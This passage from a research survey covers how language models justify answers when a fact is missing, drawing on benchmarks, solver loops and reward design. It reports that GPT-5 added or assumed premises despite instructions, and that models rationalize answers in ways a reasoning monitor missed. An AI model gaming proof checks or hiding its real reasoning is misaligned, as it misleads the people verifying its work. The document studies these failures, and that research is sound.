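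That change matters in the benefits case. If the task were to name a fact that would make the applicant eligible, "He was likely discharged because of his disability" would be a legitimate hypothesis, provided the model declared it as one. It would still be the wrong answer. Treatment is missing too, and one fact can't supply both conditions, so the correct answer would be "None".

### Do models cite the same rules each time?

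If a model relies on a rule, it should cite that rule again when someone repeats or rewords the question. Studies that reword questions usually compare only the answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics. Overall accuracy changed little, but models often switched between right and wrong answers to the same question, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%.

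Studies that compare reasons usually run the same prompt repeatedly. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, had four models judge whether workplace documents followed written instructions, with 90 runs for each judgment. The models gave the same verdict more than 99% of the time, but the evidence for it varied much more, as this selection shows.

| Instruction to check | Runs giving the most common evidence |
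|---|---|
| The text has at most 200 words | 19.4% |
| The vision statement is action-oriented | 35.2% |
| The text includes at least two project examples | 95.9% |
| The text includes a specific phrase | 99.2% |

When checking the word limit, a model might pass a document every time but report 185 words in one run and 192 in another. At least one of those counts is wrong, so the consistent verdict doesn't show that the model counted reliably. The result for the vision statement is less worrying, because a text can contain several equally good examples of action-oriented language. Shergadwala used older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He recommends using code to check anything that code can verify.

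*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) reports a similar result. In 38 of 100 combinations of model and case, the decision stayed the same over three runs while the wording of the reasons changed. The comparison counts any change of wording, so it doesn't show how often the substance of the reasons changed.

*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) comes closer to measuring rule citations. One model extracted the legal issues and the legal references for each from the same court judgments twice. For issues found in both runs, the references agreed with an F1 of 73.2, compared with 97.1 for two human experts. The model's references varied this much even with its randomness setting at zero. But the model was reporting a court's citations, not justifying a decision of its own.

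Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared the rules that different models cite. They asked models to moderate social media posts under a policy with 177 rules and to quote the parts they relied on. The rank correlation between how often Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 cited each rule was 0.82 on posts where their decisions agreed and 0.58 where they disagreed. The correlations are based on totals over many posts, so the models could have cited different rules for the same post. Forty percent of the rules were never cited by either model.

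Rewording a rule can also change how models apply it. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), models judged Korean customer-support dialogues under rules written in Korean or English. Agreement between models from different companies was 0.55 with the Korean rules and 0.71 with the English ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Having the models write a rationale first raised agreement to 0.64 and 0.78, but a gap remained. The models disagreed particularly over indirect descriptions of an exception. Depending on the model, 43% to 92% of verdicts followed the literal reading.

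Models can give different reasons without making an error. When models in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) named opposite winners for the same dispute in different runs, a legal expert reviewed pairs of their answers and found that the models had weighed the arguments differently but that none of the analyses were unsound. Even the Dax item allows some variation, since "Dax is grey" needs only R2, while "Dax is old" needs R1 and R2.

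A consistency test for missing-fact items should therefore compare citations only between replies that give the same answer. One could reword an item several times, shuffle the rule numbers and translate the citations back to the original numbering. If A and B are the sets of rules cited in two replies, their overlap is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If one reply for "Dax is old" cites R1 and R2 and the other also cites R3, the overlap is 2/3. Citing R3 is unnecessary but harmless if the argument never uses it. If the second reply cites only R2, the overlap is 1/2 and its argument has a gap. The overlap can show that the citations changed, but determining whether either argument is sound still requires the five checks.

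### Did the justification produce the answer?

Even if a justification is sound and stays the same every time, the model could have chosen its answer before writing the argument for it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) looked for signs of this inside five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families.

They gave the models four kinds of yes-or-no question, about anachronisms, sports, social behaviour and logical deduction. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it began to write its reasoning. They then averaged the activations separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and questions it went on to answer "no". The difference between the two averages gave them a direction, which they used to predict the answers to new questions.

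Most predictions outside logical deduction scored above 0.9, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Those on logical deduction scored from 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, where it raised the larger Gemma model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. This suggests that the models worked out much of the answer while writing. Missing-fact items that take several steps probably resemble logical deduction more than they resemble questions about sports.

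Cox and colleagues then added the "yes" or "no" direction to the activations while the models wrote. This often changed a right answer to a wrong one, more often than adding a random direction of the same size did. The written reasoning changed in two main ways. Sometimes the models made up a false premise that supported the new answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. At other times they stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

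The experiment shows that something other than the stated reasons can push a model towards an answer, and that the model may then invent a fact or misapply a rule to justify it. It doesn't show how often this happens when the model's activations are left unchanged. Cox and colleagues changed the activations throughout the reasoning, so in some cases the change may have produced the false premise first, which then led to the wrong answer. In a reasoning model they tested separately, the same method rarely changed the answer.

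*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put a hint at the answer in the prompt, then tried to distinguish answers that depended on the hint from answers the model would have given anyway. A detector that used the model's activations at the end of its reasoning did better than a monitor that read the written reasoning, so the activations contained evidence of the hint's influence that the monitor did not find in the text. The detector's advantage was large for the Qwen and Gemma models and smaller for Llama.

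Checking the text can also miss shortcuts on missing-fact items. A model could find its answer by a shortcut, such as copying a rule's last condition, and then write a valid proof that passes all five checks. That proof is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the fact completes the argument.

Changing the item can provide evidence, beyond the model's text, of whether the model used the rule it cited. If a model answers "Dax is old" and cites R1, one can delete R1 and ask again. Without R1, the only correct answer is "Dax is grey". A model that still answers "Dax is old" probably did not depend on R1 the first time, even though it cited it. If its answer changes to "Dax is grey", that is some evidence that it uses the rules, though one item can't rule out a lucky guess.

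## Testing whether models notice an unsupported premise

In the tasks so far, the model is either told that a fact is missing or given all the premises it needs. An ordinary question may depend on something the source doesn't contain, without any warning. A test that also omits the warning measures whether a model checks the premises at all, which is a different skill from finding the fact that would complete a proof.

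*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) gives an example based on a passage about the Normans. When a model is asked how many settlements the Normans controlled, it replies that the passage doesn't give the number. When it is asked for the total population given that they controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants, it computes 4,800. The passage is the same both times and supports neither 12 nor 400, but the second question gives the model numbers to multiply.

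### Usable and useless premises

Madiraju took primary-school maths word problems from GSM8K and attached an unsupported premise to each question. Some premises were usable, meaning that they supplied a number to calculate with ("Given that Jones sells each of them for $3"), and others were useless ("Given that Jones was born in Ohio"). The premise concerned either a person in the problem or someone not mentioned there. Each of the four combinations had 150 items, and Madiraju tested all four models on every item. The premises are made up, but nothing shows them to be false, so "validity" in the paper's title means support from the source.

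A reply "flags" the gap if it states that the question can't be answered from what was given. It "commits" if it supplies an answer anyway. A reply can do both or neither. The table shows the results for premises about a person in the problem.

| Model | Flagged: useless premise | Flagged: usable premise | Committed: useless premise | Committed: usable premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
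| Qwen2.5 3B | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |

When the premise concerned someone else, the models flagged it less often, by 8 to 23 points. All 16 comparisons were statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The drop was smaller for the larger model in each family but didn't disappear. All four models are small and far less capable than the leading models of late 2026.

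The last two columns aren't error rates. For Gemma 4 26B, the two figures for usable premises add up to 127%, so at least 27% of its replies both flagged the gap and gave an answer. Some of these may be ideal replies, such as "The problem doesn't give a price, but at $3 each the total would be $42."

The scoring is also rough, because a program did it by looking for typical phrases in the replies. Madiraju read 40 replies and found that the first version of the program had missed many of the answers. The measured effect was larger with the corrected version, but 40 replies are too few to show how accurate that version is.

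In the Jones item, a model given the useless premise wrote that it couldn't determine the total in dollars because there was no financial information. Given the usable premise, the same model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42 without comment. Madiraju describes this as stating the exact gap and then ignoring it. But the two replies answer separate prompts, and the second has no gap if the model accepts the price.

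### Asserted facts and corrupted values

In a second experiment, Madiraju either asked models about a missing fact or stated it as a premise. On GSM8K, Gemma 4 E2B flagged the missing fact in 86.7% of cases when asked about it and in 48.7% when it was stated as a premise. The rate fell by 28 percentage points for Qwen2.5 3B and by 11 for Qwen2.5 7B.

On SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about short passages, the share of items Gemma 4 E2B flagged fell from 94.7% to 52.7%, but the two Qwen models each flagged at least 94% in both conditions. The Qwen results are evidence that the effect doesn't occur in every model and on every kind of material. Madiraju calls them uninformative because the rates were already near the maximum, but that would hide a rise, and the prediction was a fall.

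In a third experiment, on Gemma 4 E2B only, Madiraju either deleted a value partway through a written solution or replaced it with a wrong one. After a deletion, the model still reached the right answer in 41.6% of cases if the value came early, 77.5% if it came in the middle and 97.9% if it came late. After a replacement, these figures fell to 18.6%, 22.5% and 34.5%. The model flagged the wrong value only 34% of the time, although it could have checked it against the problem.

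Madiraju also had the models judge whether the answer to a worked solution followed. The models accepted 78% to 99% of solutions with a deleted step, which is defensible when a reader can easily fill in the step. Gemma 4 26B rejected 29.3% of solutions with an invented supporting fact, compared with 2.0% of intact ones, so it can detect some inventions but missed most of them.

### Conditional reasoning or a failed check

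Madiraju concedes that the models in the main experiment may have done what the question asked, since nobody told them to reject premises introduced in it. Someone who asks for the total "given that" each item sells for $3 is explicitly assuming a price, and $42 is the correct answer under that assumption. People normally go along with such premises in conversation.

Two of the results are harder to explain as conditional reasoning. On SQuAD, models sometimes attributed the made-up premise to the source, with openings such as "The passage states". Conditional reasoning doesn't require this false attribution, which is an invented fact under the definition used for justifications. In the third experiment, the wrong value was part of the working, not something the user had asked the model to suppose. But Madiraju doesn't count how often the false attributions occurred, and the third experiment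 covers one small model.

Instructing models to rely only on the source would separate the two readings. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), a study of negative answers, uses a suitable wording: "Use only the provided evidence and do not use external knowledge." For Madiraju's items, the instruction would also have to make clear that a premise in the question doesn't count as evidence. If models then flagged usable and useless premises equally often, the original difference would come from conditional reasoning. If they still flagged usable premises less often, they would be failing a check they had been asked to make.

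Madiraju also recommends adding premises that contradict the source. If the price is $5 in the problem but $3 in the question, even a cooperative listener should mention the conflict.

### Asking for the fact that would settle the question

In other tests, the model should respond to a gap by asking a question. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) has 1,150 logic items about an imaginary person called Alice. Each item gives rules and some of Alice's properties, which together don't determine a target property. The model picks from a list the one property it should ask about.

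This is close to finding a missing fact, but the question must settle the target whether the reply is yes or no. With C for the theory and Q for the target, as before, and ¬ for "not", a good question asks about a property x for which

C ∪ {x} ⊨ Q and C ∪ {¬x} ⊨ ¬Q,

or the same with Q and ¬Q exchanged. In the Dax item, "Is Dax old?" fails this test. A yes makes Dax slow, but a no leaves the matter open. If the theory also had a rule that cold things that aren't old aren't slow, the question would settle the target either way.

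Without worked examples, o1-preview chose a correct question for 49.9% of the logic items, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking for 37.4%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 30.1% and GPT-4o for 27.4%. On word problems with a missing number, all four scored between 85% and 91%. Problem size may explain much of the difference, because the logic items have 38 properties on average and the word problems have only three or four variables. A simple program that searches back up to ten steps from the target solves 99.8% of the logic items. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

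Li and colleagues suggest that models can reason well and still not know what to ask. To test this, they restored the missing information and kept only the items where the model solved at least one completed version. Accuracy on the logic items hardly changed, but this is weak evidence because the filter removed few items. Even for Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, it kept 1,101 of 1,150. Each completed version has a yes-or-no answer, and an item can have several versions, so guessing would usually get at least one right.

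A separate test mixed complete and incomplete items and allowed the answer "not sure". On the logic items, the best F1 for "not sure" was 62, compared with 42 for random labels. Success at recognising that something was missing correlated only weakly (0.09) with success at identifying what it was. Unsupported-premise tests and missing-fact tasks measure these two skills separately.

### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

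Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, give a formal definition of a missing premise. Let F(P, Q) be the set of answers to question Q that follow from the premises P. Removing a premise p creates a missing-premise problem if

|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P \ {p}, Q)| ≠ 1,

meaning that there was exactly one answer before the removal and there isn't afterwards. They removed a number from each of 582 GSM8K problems, without warning the models. OpenAI's o1 pointed out the gap and declined to answer, or asked for the number, in 55.7% of cases. The figure was 46.9% for GPT-4o, 23.7% for o3-mini and 16.5% for DeepSeek-R1. On the complete problems, these models abstained less than 2% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 3,246 tokens on the incomplete problems and 1,226 on the complete ones.

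Training for reasoning seems to make models worse at abstaining. In *AbstentionBench*, which covers 20 datasets and 20 models, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that such training reduced abstention by 24% on average.

Models sometimes overlook missing information, but their reasoning traces suggest that they also sometimes notice it and answer anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, counted separately how often models mentioned the missing information in their traces and how often they abstained in their final answers. They also tried a prompt that told the model to check first whether it had everything it needed.

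| Model and prompt | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Right answers to complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen 14B), ordinary prompt | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen 14B), told to check | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking, ordinary prompt | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking, told to check | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |

With the ordinary prompt, the models stated the gap and then answered anyway in the same reply in about 60% of the cases where they noticed it. With the instruction, they abstained in at least 90% of the cases where they noticed the gap. Much of the failure is therefore default behaviour. But even when told to look, Qwen3 overlooked 27% of the gaps and the DeepSeek model 44%.

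Instructions don't always help. Madiraju tested one prompt on one very small model, Gemma 4 E2B, telling it to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that models identified what was missing within about the first quarter of a reasoning trace. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but don't act on that information.

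Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested people, who recognised unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the reasoning models and spent no longer on them than on answerable ones. But the comparison favours the people, because they saw examples of both kinds of question and then chose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable". The models had to write a free reply, although their prompt warned that information might be missing.

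Abstaining isn't always the most useful response. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five responses. One of its 274 items asks how many problems Olivia got right in a contest where she answered all ten and scored 29. Right answers add points and wrong ones subtract points, but the item doesn't give the amounts. The replies in the table are invented for illustration.

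| Response | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Invents the missing values silently | "Olivia got 7 right." | 0 |
| States an assumption | "Assuming 5 points for a right answer and 2 off for a wrong one, 7." | 25 |
| Abstains | "There isn't enough information." | 50 |
| Gives a conditional answer | "With a points for a right answer and b off for a wrong one, (29 + 10b)/(a + b)." | 75 |
| Asks | "How many points is each answer worth?" | 100 |

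Among the existing models the researchers compared, GPT-5 had the highest average score, 20.07, which is below the 25 a model would get by openly stating an assumption every time. Models they trained for this task scored up to 57.20. The scores reflect the researchers' preferences, and other rankings are possible. In a missing-fact task, openly assuming the missing fact is the right response, but here it earns 25 because the person asking wants an answer they can rely on. A model trained to do well on one kind of test could therefore do worse on the other.

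### When no single fact is enough

ProofWriter's "None" items lie between these two kinds of test. The model has to look for a missing fact, but sometimes there isn't one. The T5 model that Tafjord and colleagues fine-tuned recognised 97.7% of these items.

The model did not get its high recall by answering "None" too often. On D3-Ab it got about 390 of the 7,067 questions wrong, including roughly 50 whose correct answer was "None". Even if every other error was a mistaken "None", those errors would make up only about 7% of the questions that had an answer.

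The result still doesn't show that a model would notice a gap without prompting. T5 had trained on thousands of similar items and learned that "None" was a possible output. Other models also do well when asked directly. Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026), in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, removed one to four statements from the premises of medical classifications and asked o4-mini whether the rest were sufficient. Its F1 was about 93 regardless of how many statements they removed.

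### One theory in four versions

A matched design can separate these skills by presenting the same theory in several versions. The following set uses the five rules of the Dax item: things that are both wet and old are grey (R1), things that are both grey and cold are slow (R2), tired things are old (R3), things that are both heavy and loud are slow (R4), and tired things are not wet (R5). Any missing fact must be consistent with the theory.

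| Version | Facts about Dax | Question | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Wet, cold, old | Is Dax slow? | Yes, by R1 and R2. |
| One fact missing | Wet, cold | Is Dax slow? | That doesn't follow, but it would if Dax were old (or grey). |
| No single fact sufficient | Wet | Is Dax slow? | That doesn't follow, and no single fact would make it follow. |
| False premise supplied | Wet, cold | Given that Dax is tired, is Dax slow? | Dax can't be tired, because Dax is wet (R5). Without that premise, it doesn't follow that Dax is slow. |

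A model that accepts the false premise can apply R3, R1 and R2 and conclude that Dax is slow without using R5. A solver can confirm all four answers with the same tests that produce the answer sets.

The complete version of a problem shows whether a model reports gaps even when nothing is missing. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) separates a correct "unknown" from an overcautious one, given when the answer does follow. Without the complete version, both would look correct. Excessive caution isn't the usual problem, however. *RPCBench* (2026) tests 11 models on requests for recommendations. The models flagged 49% of requests with a flawed premise and only 0.55% of the matching sound ones.

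Each version should come with two prompts. The first asks only the question in the table. The second also tells the model to rely only on the theory, name any missing fact, and point out any premise the theory contradicts. Comparing the results would show how much of a model's failure comes from not being asked to check.

Madiraju's experiment lacks a control, which one more question would supply. With the facts "wet" and "cold", the question "Given that Dax is old, is Dax slow?" has a premise that is unsupported but possible. Under the first prompt, "yes" is a reasonable conditional answer. Under the second, the model should add that "Dax is old" is not among the theory's facts.

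Each version needs its own score, because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them. In *ClosureBench*, Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026) gave models the same scenarios under different rules, which treated missing information as unknown, as false, or as false only in certain areas. Overall accuracy ranged from 71.2% to 99.9%, but accuracy on the scenarios where the right answer changes with the rule ranged from 18.2% to 99.3%.

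The false-premise version can also give partial credit. BrokenArXiv, a test in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), asks models to prove false mathematical statements. A model gets no points for claiming a proof and three for pointing out that the statement is false. The judge has separate categories for replies that change the statement or admit a limitation. A comparable reply about Dax would decline to conclude that Dax is slow but not mention the conflict between "tired" and "wet".

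## Reducing errors with logic solvers and training

Two ways to reduce wrong answers and invented facts are to check the model's output with a logic solver and to train the model to reason better. The solver is easier to start with because it needs no training data and its check is exact.

### Proposing and verifying

In a propose-and-verify loop, the model suggests an answer and the solver accepts or rejects it:

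1. A program loads the theory in logical form and confirms that the target doesn't already follow.
2. The model proposes one fact other than the target.
3. The solver adds the fact and tests whether the target now follows and whether anything contradicts the theory.
4. If the fact fails, the program tells the model why, and the model tries again, up to a fixed limit.

In the Dax item, the model might first propose "Dax is heavy", which isn't enough, then "Dax is tired", which contradicts the theory, and finally "Dax is old", which passes.

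Any fact that passes the solver's check makes the target follow, but the loop may run out of tries before it finds one. Passing also doesn't show that the fact is true. The solver accepts both "Dax is grey" and "Dax is old", even if only one is true. A false fact is harmless in a made-up puzzle but can do harm in a diagnosis.

The loop doesn't check the model's written justification either. One remedy is to replace the justification with the solver's own proof, which can't contain invented facts but doesn't show how the model found its answer.

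Retries also inflate a model's score. A program that picked five different facts at random from the 15 candidates other than the target would guess "grey" or "old" 57% of the time. A benchmark that allows retries should therefore also report first-try scores.

For generated items like this one, a solver can test every candidate without the model. The loop is useful when the theory exists only in English, when there are too many candidates to test, or when the missing fact has to be plausible as well as sufficient.

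### Supplying common sense

ARGOS, the system in *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic*, uses this kind of loop for true-or-false questions that the premises leave open. The solver first lists every basic statement that the premises imply. The model takes one or two of these as conditions and completes a rule, such as "If the fox turns white in winter, it reflects the sun". If the model scores the rule above 0.3 for both common sense and relevance, ARGOS adds it and runs the solver again.

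The table compares ARGOS with a solver that gets no extra premises and with a majority vote over 20 arguments written by the model. FOLIO contains logic problems written by people, CLUTRR has questions about family relations, and QUAIL has reading comprehension questions.

| Test | Solver alone | Llama 3 8B: vote | Llama 3 8B: ARGOS | Llama 3 70B: vote | Llama 3 70B: ARGOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
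| FOLIO | 43% | 71% | 81% | 77% | 80% |
| CLUTRR | 50% | 69% | 76% | 69% | 78% |
| QUAIL | 53% | 68% | 82% | 75% | 80% |

The solver alone does no better than guessing because the premises are incomplete. ARGOS also accepts some answers that the solver hasn't proved. In each round, the model votes five times, and ARGOS accepts the result if enough votes agree. The required share starts at 100% and falls by 10 percentage points each round.

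On CLUTRR, where the researchers could reconstruct the full set of family rules, none of the added rules changed the logically correct answer. In 65% of the problems, the smaller Llama model added something that mattered to the proof. With the larger model, ARGOS corrected 112 answers that the vote had got wrong, but it also changed 35 correct answers to wrong ones.

The paper argues that the choice of additions can't affect the answer as long as they are common sense and consistent with the premises. This doesn't hold for made-up theories. "Wet, cold things are slow" and "Wet, cold things are not slow" are each consistent with the Dax theory, and common sense favours neither, but they give opposite answers.

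*Abductive Inference in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Lin, 2025) proposes a less formal method for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. If the evidence seems insufficient, a language model suggests missing premises. A second model checks them for contradictions with the evidence, and the system searches for documents that support them. The search helps test whether a premise is true, which a logic solver can't do.

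However, no step tests whether the premise makes the answer follow. The formula for ranking premises also gives higher scores to those that the evidence already entails, which aren't missing. Lin reports 61.5% on EntailmentBank, a set of questions with multi-step explanations, compared with 54.3% for ordinary retrieval. The improvement is weakly supported, because the datasets in the results differ from those in the description of the experiments, and the paper gives no results for the test of each component that it announces.

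### When the translation is wrong

A solver tests formulas, so the accuracy of its answer depends on the translation from English. In *From Hypothesis to Premises*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured how often a solver reached the right answer from GPT-4's translations. It did so for 83% of ProofWriter's deduction questions, 74% of FOLIO and 43% of AR-LSAT, a set of puzzles from law school admission tests. These rates measure translation quality only indirectly, since a bad translation can lead to a right answer by luck, but they suggest that template English is much easier to translate than ordinary prose.

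Translation errors also reduce ARGOS's advantage. The main results exclude problems that Claude Opus 4 failed to translate. Including them lowered the smaller Llama model's accuracy from 80% to 78% on FOLIO and from 82% to 73% on QUAIL.

Newer models translate problems into formal statements more accurately. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a detector for mathematics problems that have exactly one answer. If the proof checker Lean accepts two different answers to the same formal statement, the statement can't be faithful to the problem. The detector flagged 1.8% of 626 problems translated by GPT-5.6 Sol. The true error rate could be higher, because the detector misses mistranslations that allow only one answer.

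Missing-fact items allow a similar test. The target must not follow from the theory before the missing fact is added, and the theory should be consistent. If the translated version fails either condition, the translation is probably wrong.

The loop itself can cause errors if the model is able to edit the theory. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems into Lean and then, in a separate stage, prove the conclusions. The prompt for the second stage told the models not to change the translated premises, but GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs. Of the 105 cases the researchers classified, GPT-5 assumed the conclusion it was supposed to prove in 59, added general knowledge in 17 and added premises with no basis in 13.

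GPT-5 tended to add premises after failing. On problems where it added premises in some runs but not others, the runs with additions averaged 2.06 attempts and the others averaged 1.31. Kim and colleagues found no systematic problem of this kind when the models translated and proved in a single pass.

A program can catch added premises by comparing the theory before and after they were added. It can't catch a premise that was wrong from the start, which was DeepSeek-R1's usual error. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. Nothing in the premises links the two. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were the conclusion, which made the proof trivial.

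Feedback from a proof checker can also hide mistakes that a user needs to see. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and revises the translation until it compiles. Experts judged that the system misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the revisions silently corrected a small error, such as a missing matrix transpose, although the system was instructed to preserve the student's meaning.

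The safest arrangement is to finalize the theory before the loop starts and let the model submit only one fact. A separate check should then compare the formulas with the English. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) offers a suitably strict rubric, under which a rule fails if no sentence states it, even if the rule is true. The rubric also covers other faults, such as reversed implications and extra conditions.

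### When the model checks itself

A model can check its own steps without a solver. Tafjord and colleagues tried this on deduction in an open world. After their T5 model wrote a whole proof at once, they asked the same model whether each step was true, such as "these two facts and this rule imply that Charlie is young".

The model had trained on questions with proofs up to three steps deep. The last column of the table is for a second version, which derives one conclusion at a time and adds it to the theory before deriving the next.

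| Proof depth | Right answer | Correct proof | Correct proof that passes the model's own check | Correct proof, built one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.8% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 99.3% | 71.4% | 66.1% | 96.5% |
| 5 | 93.7% | 35.1% | 16.4% | 86.4% |

The fall from 94.3% to 16.4% has two causes. The main one is that only 35.1% of the proofs are correct at depth 5. The other is that the model confirms fewer than half of those correct proofs. Tafjord and colleagues explain that a proof counts as correct if it connects the right facts and rules, while the check also depends on the conclusions written between them. A model can cite the right rules in the right order and still misstate what follows from them.

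Longer training examples largely solve the problem. After the model trained on proofs up to depth 5, 90.8% of its proofs at that depth were correct and passed the check. Building proofs one step at a time helps even without such examples. Tafjord and colleagues count these step-by-step proofs as verified by definition, which means only that the model actually took each step, and about 14% of them were still wrong at depth 5.

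The method in *From Hypothesis to Premises* also relies on the model to check its own work. Despite the title, it tests whether a given conclusion follows and doesn't look for a missing fact. It translates only the sentences the model is confident about, leaves the rest in English, and works backwards from the conclusion. Under one of its stopping rules, it declares the conclusion false if a step reached this way contradicts a premise. This is risky because another rule could still prove the conclusion. If the Dax theory also stated that Dax is not loud, for example, working backwards through the rule about heavy, loud things would lead to a contradiction, but Dax could still be slow by being grey and cold.

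### Training on the reasoning as well as the answer

Verification leaves the model as it was. *CEDAR-GRPO* describes a way to change the model through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces replies and training makes the better ones more likely. The method builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes four replies, and each reply's reward counts relative to the others in its group. The reward is

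R = (correctness + coverage + direction) / 3.

A program scores correctness as 1 or 0 from the final answer. The judge model gpt-oss-120b scores the other two parts, coverage and direction, from the reasoning trace. Coverage is the share of details in the question that the trace connects to its hypothesis. Direction is 1 if the trace reasons from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and checks it against the evidence, and 0.5 if it mixes the two.

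Because the weights are equal, a wrong answer with full marks for its reasoning earns 2/3, more than the 1/3 for a right answer with no marks for its reasoning. Training could therefore favour a wrong reply over a right one in the same group of four.

The researchers trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 1,920 examples from seven sources. The model has to produce a hypothesis in three sources (AbductionRules, a set of simple ciphers and a set of list transformations) and assess or select explanations or evidence in the other four. The researchers used AbductionRules only for training, so the paper does not report whether the models improved on it.

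The models then took 11 tests not used in their training. All four improved on every test, by 7.4 points on average over the original models and 2.7 points over models trained on correctness alone. The largest gain was on murder mysteries, where a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 26.4% to 57.2%, though training on correctness alone reached 56.4%.

NeuLR, which uses random names, is the only one of the 11 tests that involves inferring a missing fact. The researchers trained two of the models in several other ways to find out which parts of the method matter.

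| Training | Qwen3 4B on NeuLR | DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen 7B) on NeuLR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 31.5% |
| Imitating written solutions | 33.25% | 33.25% |
| Correctness only, general reasoning tasks | 37.75% | 34.25% |
| Correctness only | 38.75% | 33.0% |
| Correctness and coverage | 39.0% | 33.75% |
| Correctness and direction | 40.0% | 33.75% |
| Full reward | 40.5% | 35.5% |
| Full reward, only tasks that require a hypothesis | 40.25% | 41.25% |
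| Full reward, only tasks that assess explanations or evidence | 35.0% | 33.25% |

Qwen3 4B got 7 more answers right out of 400 with the full reward than with the correctness reward alone, which could be chance. The consistent gains across models and tests are better evidence that the extra rewards help somewhat.

The choice of training tasks seems to matter more for inferring missing facts. The DeepSeek model did best after training only on tasks that require a hypothesis, getting 23 more answers right than after training on the full mixture. The full mixture gave better average results over the 11 tests, so the best choice depends on the goal. Abductive training did much better overall than training on general reasoning tasks, but it had no clear advantage on NeuLR.

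### Fewer inventions or different wording?

The paper doesn't count invented facts, but it includes an example in which they seem to disappear. Brad gazes into a fountain and walks away whistling, and the model must decide whether he wished on a shooting star or with a penny. The model trained on correctness alone chose the star and made up tall buildings that block the sky and a reflection of the star in the water. The model trained with the full reward chose the penny and kept closer to the text.

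The coverage reward wouldn't reliably prevent this, because the judge checks whether the trace explains how each detail connects to the hypothesis, not whether the connection is in the source. The made-up reflection connects the fountain to the star, so it could earn credit.

The direction reward is poorly suited to logical justifications. A sound justification begins "Suppose Dax is old" and derives that Dax is slow, but the judge scores that order as 0. The fallacy "The squirrel is round, so it must be smart" could score 1 because it goes from evidence to explanation. The reward makes more sense for the earlier search for the missing fact, which should work back from the target.

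The traces did change in the ways the researchers rewarded. On NeuLR, the DeepSeek model's coverage rose from 23% to 55% and its direction score from 0.2 to 0.58, but its accuracy rose by only 4 points. A different judge, Gemini 3 Flash, made these measurements using nearly the same definitions, which the researchers acknowledge may be circular. They recommend human evaluation.

They also measured five habits that they hadn't rewarded, such as rejecting alternatives and correcting mistakes, and all five became more common on average. One of these, appealing to what is typical or likely, is a doubtful improvement when solving NeuLR problems, because nobody knows what is typical of an individual called "NPuF52pT". The judge found 0.9 such appeals per trace before training and 1.1 after, so either it misread the traces or the model was making appeals that had no basis.

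To test this directly, researchers could ask the original model, the one trained on correctness and the one trained with the full reward to justify their NeuLR answers, then use a logic program to count the invented facts. They should report the count per statement as well as per reply, because training can change the length of the justifications.

The same program could supply the reward, adding points for a fact that passes the solver check and subtracting points for each invented fact. Rewarding the share of supported statements would be less safe, because a model could raise its score by repeating facts from the theory. The program should also require the target to follow from the facts and rules the model cites. Otherwise, the model could avoid every penalty by writing no justification.
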